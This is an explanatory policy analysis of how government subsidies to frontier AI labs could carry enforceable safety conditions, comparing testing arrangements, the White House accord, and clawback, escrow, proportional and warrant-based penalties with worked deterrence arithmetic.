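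The workload would be manageable with better funding. Khan estimated that there were roughly five leading labs. If each released four covered models a year, the centre would carry out 20 tests a year of 30 days each, or fewer than two at a time on average. Internal models and large updates would add to the number of tests. Congress could pay for the tests by setting aside part of the subsidy. One percent of a $10 billion award would be $100 million, ten times the centre's current budget.

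The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director, so if NIST ran an AI subsidy as it runs the CHIPS awards, the same person would oversee both the payments and the tests. More money wouldn't remove this conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection to the June order, under which the NSA both sets the standard for advanced models and decides which models meet it.

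The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already work with the agencies involved, have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. This looks like the best option for a subsidised lab. However, it would add a step to a 30-day test, and the centres have yet to show they can keep up with the labs' release schedules.

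Private auditors are another possibility. An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for independent audits from 2028. But Khan noted that there are barely any certified AI auditors yet, and that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would check whether a lab followed its own policy, not whether its public reports were complete. A lab that hires an evaluator can also limit the evaluator's access or end the contract. A subsidy agreement should therefore let the government choose the evaluator, and should forbid the lab from dismissing it.

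### How does the White House accord compare?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and has no penalty. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

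- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and ensure that they don't hack other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The accord lacks most of the features that make the expansion limit work. It sets no threshold, deadline or term, and it doesn't require companies to notify the government before they train or release a model. The companies choose their own auditors and will meet to develop standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would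 monitor compliance.

Even so, a subsidy agreement could turn three of the four commitments into enforceable conditions with little redrafting. An official can easily check whether a lab has an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and whether the auditor delivered its report by a set date. The companies would find it awkward to call these terms unreasonable, because they have already promised to meet them "regardless of whether this is required", and the accord accepts that writing the steps into law may make sense.

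The promise that models won't hack other systems is harder to write like the expansion limit. A contract that demanded repayment after any such incident would punish a lab for reporting one. The agreement could instead require the lab to report every incident and let the outside auditor examine the cause. It would also need to set a minimum standard for the audit, or a lab could satisfy the condition by hiring a firm that asks few questions.

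## Would the threat of repayment hold an AI lab to its obligations?

A clawback deters a lab from breaking an obligation if the lab expects to lose at least as much as it would gain. For a lab that weighs only money, the condition is:

p × q × A ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the government finds and punishes the breach, q is the share of the award it can recover, A is the award, and G is the lab's gain from the breach. The left side is the expected penalty.

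Suppose a lab has received $8 billion, roughly the size of Intel's award, and p and q are both 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × $8 billion, or $2 billion. A lab that would gain $1 billion from a breach should comply, but one that would gain $3 billion would still profit from it. The value of q is close to the 46 percent that Ohio ordered General Motors to repay, but p is a guess because Commerce has never publicly used either national-security clawback.

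### Is $2 billion enough?

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue (its current sales projected over a year) of about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, it would take in $2 billion in about 15 days. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that an earlier press figure of $70 billion was about $20 billion too high.

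A lab's gain from breaking a condition depends on how much delay it avoids. Suppose a new model would raise a lab's revenue from $50 billion a year to $60 billion, and the lab skips a 30-day outside test to launch it sooner. The lab gains about $820 million in revenue, and less in profit, so an expected penalty of $2 billion should be enough to deter it. But if the lab expects the test to reveal a fault that would take six months to fix, skipping the test is worth about $5 billion, and the same penalty is too small when the test matters most.

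| Case | p | q | Award | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.5 | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Early public launch by a lab that can pay | 0.9 | 0.9 | $8 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Secret transfer of model weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | $8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Award the size of SandboxAQ's | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5 billion | $0.125 billion |
| Tax credit on $100 billion of data centres | 0.5 | 0.5 | $35 billion | $8.75 billion |

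Even if the government were certain to detect a breach and recover the full award, the lab couldn't lose more than the award. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If beating a rival to market raised that valuation by 1 percent, its owners would gain $12.5 billion, more than the $8 billion award. A clawback of this size can enforce a duty that delays the lab by a few weeks, but probably not one that makes it lose its lead.

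### What does the formula leave out?

A lab publicly found in breach could lose customers, particularly banks, hospitals and government agencies that need to trust its models. It could also lose later public support. American states gave more subsidies to companies that had met their job targets, and an AI lab might similarly expect another award or a large government contract. If losing that support would cost the lab $10 billion, the expected penalty in the starting example rises from $2 billion to 0.5 × ($4 billion + $10 billion), or $7 billion. The threat of losing future support could therefore deter a lab more than the threat of repaying what it has already received.

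Other omissions also weaken the threat. The CHIPS rule charges no interest for the years before a final finding. If a lab discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, an $8 billion debt due in four years costs it about $5.5 billion in today's money. The people who decide whether to comply may also bear little of the loss. An executive who earns a bonus for an early launch may have left by the time the government demands repayment. Requiring a named executive to certify compliance, as the CHIPS rule does when a company abandons an expansion, would give that person a reason to check.

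Some labs would keep their obligations without the threat of repayment, because their leaders or staff care about safety. At these labs, the clawback is mostly useful when a rival is about to launch first, because it gives people who want to delay their own launch a financial argument against colleagues who want to go ahead.

### Could a failing lab repay the money?

OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That loss is larger than the whole award in the example. A lab with such losses can repay a large award only while investors keep funding it.

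Investors were still funding OpenAI in November, when it completed the first $11 billion of its new funding round. But a lab that can raise that much privately can also do without $8 billion from the government, and may refuse the conditions. A lab that has run out of investors would accept the conditions but couldn't pay the money back. The threat of repayment is therefore strongest for labs between these extremes, which want the money and could still return it.

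Economists call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it legally owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied how this affects accident prevention. A company with $1 billion can lose no more from a debt of $8 billion than from a debt of $1 billion, so it takes too little care. If the lab in the starting example had only $1 billion, q would fall from 0.5 to at most 0.125, and the expected penalty would fall from $2 billion to at most $500 million.

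#### Where does the government stand in the queue?

In an American bankruptcy, lenders with security over property collect from that property first. Some other debts, such as recent taxes and wages, come next, and ordinary unsecured creditors share what remains. Another federal law puts the government ahead of other creditors when a debtor is insolvent, but it doesn't apply in bankruptcy cases. A demand to repay a grant would therefore probably rank as an ordinary unsecured debt. A clawed-back tax credit might rank higher, because the amount owed would be a tax.

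The lab might also use bankruptcy to escape the award agreement itself. American law lets a bankrupt company reject some contracts that both sides still have to perform, which usually leaves the other side with an unsecured claim for damages. A safety duty that Congress had also written into law would survive the rejection.

A lab can weaken the government's position by borrowing more. Che and Spier, two economists, studied companies that use secured debt to keep assets away from the people they injure. They recommended limiting how much debt can rank ahead of the victims and making any further borrowing rank behind them. An award agreement could copy this, for example by letting the lab pledge $20 billion of chips and buildings to lenders and requiring later lenders to rank behind the government.

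#### Did Wolfspeed's bankruptcy cost the programme anything?

Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide chips, signed nonbinding preliminary terms in October 2024 for a CHIPS award of up to $750 million, NIST announced. Payment depended on construction and operating milestones, and Wolfspeed also had to raise $750 million in new debt. By spring 2025, the company had about $6.5 billion of debt and had received none of the grant because it hadn't refinanced its existing notes as the terms required, according to Carolina Journal's *Durham-based Wolfspeed to file for bankruptcy within weeks*.

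Wolfspeed went through bankruptcy that summer and emerged on 29 September 2025. The grant programme lost no money because Commerce had made no final award and so had nothing to recover.

Wolfspeed did collect the tax credit for chip factories, receiving $186.5 million in refunds in its 2025 fiscal year and another $698.6 million after the bankruptcy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wolfspeed emerges from bankruptcy, receives $698.6M from IRS* (2025). The credit rewards investment the company has already made, so these payments were not losses. But they show that a government can hold back a grant from a struggling company while still paying it through a tax credit, which nobody negotiates.

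The case also gives some idea of what might have happened if Commerce had paid the $750 million and then demanded it back. Wolfspeed (2026) reported that its general unsecured creditors were to be paid in full. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker that had lent it money without security, got only about a quarter of the $2.1 billion it was owed, in the form of notes with a face value of $204 million, shares that Wolfspeed valued at $292 million and a warrant worth about $32 million. Commerce's claim could have been treated either way.

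#### How could the government protect its money?

The simplest protection is to pay in stages. Suppose the government has paid half of the $8 billion and can recover half of what it has paid. A punished lab would lose the unpaid $4 billion and repay $2 billion, so with p at 0.5 the expected penalty is $3 billion, compared with $2 billion if the government had paid the full amount upfront. However, the expected penalty falls with each new payment because the government has less left to withhold.

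Withholding can also harm a company that has done nothing wrong. Wolfspeed's shares fell to a 27-year low in March 2025, when investors doubted that its CHIPS grant would arrive, as The Star's *Chipmaker Wolfspeed's shares hit 27-year low over uncertain federal funding* (2025) reported. Its lenders still take the grant into account. The interest rate on its main secured notes can fall by two percentage points if the company reduces that debt below $1 billion and receives at least $450 million of CHIPS money. A lab's lenders would probably take public money into account too, so withholding a payment could also raise the lab's borrowing costs.

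The government could instead keep part of the award in escrow until the lab has met its obligations. Wolfspeed's bankruptcy plan used a small escrow for a different purpose, setting aside $15 million in case regulators didn't approve Renesas's new stake. When they approved it, $10 million went back to Wolfspeed and $5 million to noteholders, under rules the parties had agreed in advance. But a lab can't spend money in escrow, and in a rescue it may need every dollar at once, so a claim on its property is more practical. The Treasury recovered its loan to Yellow, the bankrupt trucking company, because the loan was secured by property.

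An AI lab may have little property worth claiming. It often rents its data centres, and its chips lose value quickly. Model weights could be valuable, but the government couldn't safely auction them. It might still want a claim on the weights so that other creditors couldn't sell them to a dangerous buyer.

Another approach is to require the lab to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that an asset requirement can make companies more careful, but can also shut out companies whose work would be worthwhile. He also found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe how careful a company is. Insurers would have difficulty observing this in an AI lab's internal work.

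If a richer company owns the lab, the government should make the owner guarantee the repayment. Otherwise, a large technology company could put its AI work in a thinly funded subsidiary and risk very little. Pommey (2026) studied companies that act through agents who can't pay penalties, and found that the best regulation can place the whole penalty on the company that hired the agent.

### Would a government punish a lab it needs?

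In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a sensible government may fail to carry out its threats. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't protect any houses there. But once enough people have built, protecting the houses becomes the better choice. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this problem "time inconsistency", because the best policy before people act is no longer the best policy afterwards.

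A clawback has the same problem. When the government signs the agreement, it wants the lab to believe it will have to repay $8 billion if it breaches the terms. After a breach, taking the money could delay a data centre, eliminate jobs or weaken a lab that supplies the armed forces. An official may decide that waiving repayment is better for the country, and a lab that expects this has less reason to comply.

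The probability p is the chance that the government finds a breach multiplied by the chance that it punishes a breach it has found. If the government finds 80 percent of breaches but punishes only a quarter of those, p is 0.2. The expected penalty in the starting example then falls to $800 million, slightly less than the lab could gain by skipping a 30-day test. Better inspectors wouldn't help much, because even if they found every breach, the expected penalty would rise only to $1 billion.

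The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a related problem in socialist economies, where state-owned companies could lose money for years because the state covered their losses. Their managers therefore had little reason to control costs. The expectation of help shaped their behaviour even before they needed it. Senator Warren fears that AI companies also expect to be rescued. In a letter that Quartz quoted, she described their strategy as "take on enough debt, make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout". A lab that expects a rescue would also expect the government to forgive a clawback, since it makes little sense to take $8 billion from a company and then lend it $8 billion to survive.

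Competition between labs makes the threat more believable. When David Sacks ruled out a bailout, he argued that several labs can do the same work. If so, the government can punish one and buy from another. The threat is weaker if all the labs break the same rule or if one has a large lead.

#### Can a law force the government to act?

Congress could take the choice away from officials, as it tried to do with the Technology Clawback in the U.S. Code. But a requirement to recover the full award has no effect if the Secretary never makes a finding. A law for AI labs should therefore make someone else responsible for the finding, such as an inspector general, or at least require the agency to publish a decision by a fixed date.

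The law could also scale the penalty to the breach, so that an official can act without putting the lab's survival at risk. An official who would never take $8 billion from an important lab over a late incident report might take $80 million.

A third approach is for the law to forbid each new payment until an outside evaluator certifies that the lab has met its obligations. If officials do nothing, the lab then gets no more money, whereas under an ordinary clawback it keeps what it was paid. This is probably the best protection against a government that is reluctant to act, but the rule has to be in a statute, because an agency and a company can agree to delete a contract term, as Commerce and Intel did with the milestones.

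### Would owning shares make the government less strict?

As with Intel, the government could lose more on its shares in an AI lab than it recovered through a clawback. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI has discussed would be worth $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a 12.8 percent fall in the share price would cancel out an $8 billion clawback. With the 50 percent stake that Senator Sanders wants, a fall of 1.3 percent would be enough.

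Ownership can also help the government enforce the rules. A director appointed by the government could hear about a planned launch months in advance, and a large shareholder can vote against managers who take too many risks. The table shows how these effects might combine, using invented probabilities to illustrate the trade-off.

| Government's position | Chance of finding a breach | Chance of punishing it | p |
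|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Shares with a board seat | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Shares without votes or a board seat | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

A passive stake is the worst of the three for enforcement, because the government takes on the conflict of interest and gets no extra information. Commerce took this kind of stake in SandboxAQ. A board seat is better, but a director normally has a legal duty to the company, which could make it hard for the director to pass confidential plans to a regulator.

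The government can get most of the information without owning shares in the lab. An award agreement can give an evaluator access to models, usage logs and launch plans, and can protect employees who report a breach. That weakens the case for owning shares as a safety measure, though taxpayers may still want part of the profits.

If the government owns shares, it could put them in an independent fund that has no say in enforcement. This would reduce the conflict of interest for the official who judges a breach, but a president who wanted a high share price could still put pressure on that official. Voters might also be reluctant to see the company penalized if the fund paid them dividends. A $62.5 billion stake is worth only about $180 per American, so few people would oppose a penalty to protect it. A 50 percent stake would be worth about $1,800 each, which might lead some people to oppose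 one.

### What if the damage can't be undone?

Repayment can't undo a serious accident. Suppose a lab skips a safety test and criminals use its model to disable hospitals and power stations, causing $100 billion of damage. The full $8 billion repayment would equal 8 percent of the damage, and it would go to the Treasury, not the victims. If the lab had published the model's weights, the government also couldn't stop other criminals from using them.

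A clawback penalizes the breach, which usually happens before any accident. If a lab skips the test on ten models and only the tenth causes harm, the government could have acted on any of the nine earlier breaches, whereas a duty to pay for accidents would apply only after the tenth. This is a good reason to attach the penalty to failures to test, give notice or report, rather than to proven damage.

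Prior notice also gives the government a chance to act before the breach. If a lab must announce each launch 45 days ahead, an official can check whether it has booked an outside test and, if it hasn't, warn it that its next payment is at risk. The agreement could also let the government ask a court to stop the launch, as Intel's original agreement did for the guardrails.

Payments have to stop quickly for this to work, because an AI lab can release a model to millions of people in a day. Suppose the government pays the $8 billion in 16 quarterly instalments of $500 million. If it had to finish a seven-month review first, like the one for chip plants, the lab would collect at least two more instalments, or $1 billion, after launching an untested model. The agreement should suspend payments on the day of the launch if the evaluator hasn't confirmed that it had its full testing period, which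 an official could check by comparing two dates.

Even a well-designed penalty only makes breaches less common. That may be good enough for late reports, but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe on its first release. For such a model, the government would need the power to block the release, with the clawback as a backup.

### Which penalty would an official actually use?

The CHIPS Act contains two designs, full recovery for technology breaches and progressive recovery for construction delays. Intel's warrant suggests a third, in which a breach lets the government buy shares cheaply. Applied to the $8 billion award, they might look like this:

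| Breach | Full recovery | Proportional recovery | Warrant on 0.5 percent of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report one week late | $8 billion | $80 million | Not triggered |
| Launch 10 days before the testing period ends | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Deliberate transfer of weights to a foreign entity of concern | $8 billion | $8 billion | $6.25 billion |

The proportional column is based on an assumed penalty of 1 percent of the award for each week a report is late and 2 percent for each day a launch is early. The warrant column is based on the assumptions that the lab is worth $1.25 trillion and that the government pays almost nothing for the shares.

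Officials would probably use *full recovery* least, even though it looks the strictest. Suppose that, in proven cases of early launch, an official would demand $8 billion under full recovery 5 percent of the time, and $1.6 billion under the proportional rule 60 percent of the time. The average penalty is then $400 million under full recovery and $960 million under the proportional rule, so the proportional rule deters more. Full recovery would deter as much only if the official used it in at least 12 percent of cases. It also gives a lab no reason to stop after its first breach, because the lab already owes everything.

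*Proportional recovery* is the design officials are most likely to apply to ordinary breaches. Ohio settled for a partial refund from General Motors, and Foxconn has paid the village of Mount Pleasant under a formula, without a dispute over fault. But the rate has to be high enough to deter a breach. In the earlier example, launching 10 days early brings in about $270 million. With p and q both at 0.5, a $1.6 billion penalty has an expected cost of $400 million, so the lab should wait. At 1 percent a day, the expected cost would be only $200 million, and the lab would do better to launch.

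A *warrant* takes no cash from the lab, so an official needn't worry that using it would stop the lab's work or bankrupt it. If the lab's value tripled to $3.75 trillion, the shares covered by the warrant would be worth $18.75 billion, more than twice the award. If the government could buy those shares for close to zero, rather than the $20 a share in Intel's warrant, the threat would remain even when the lab's share price fell, unless the lab failed completely.

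But the warrant would make the government a shareholder just after the lab had broken the rules, which would create conflicts of interest. The law could require the government to sell the shares within a year. That would be easy with a listed company and harder with OpenAI, which has put off its listing until at least 2027. Governments also have much less experience with warrants as a penalty than with partial refunds, so whether officials would use them is harder to predict.

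The designs can be combined. A fixed schedule could cover late reports and early launches, with penalties deducted first from payments the government hasn't yet made. A warrant could cover serious or repeated breaches by a lab that is short of cash. Full recovery would then apply only to deliberate acts, such as giving model weights to a foreign entity of concern, for which an official would have strong public support.
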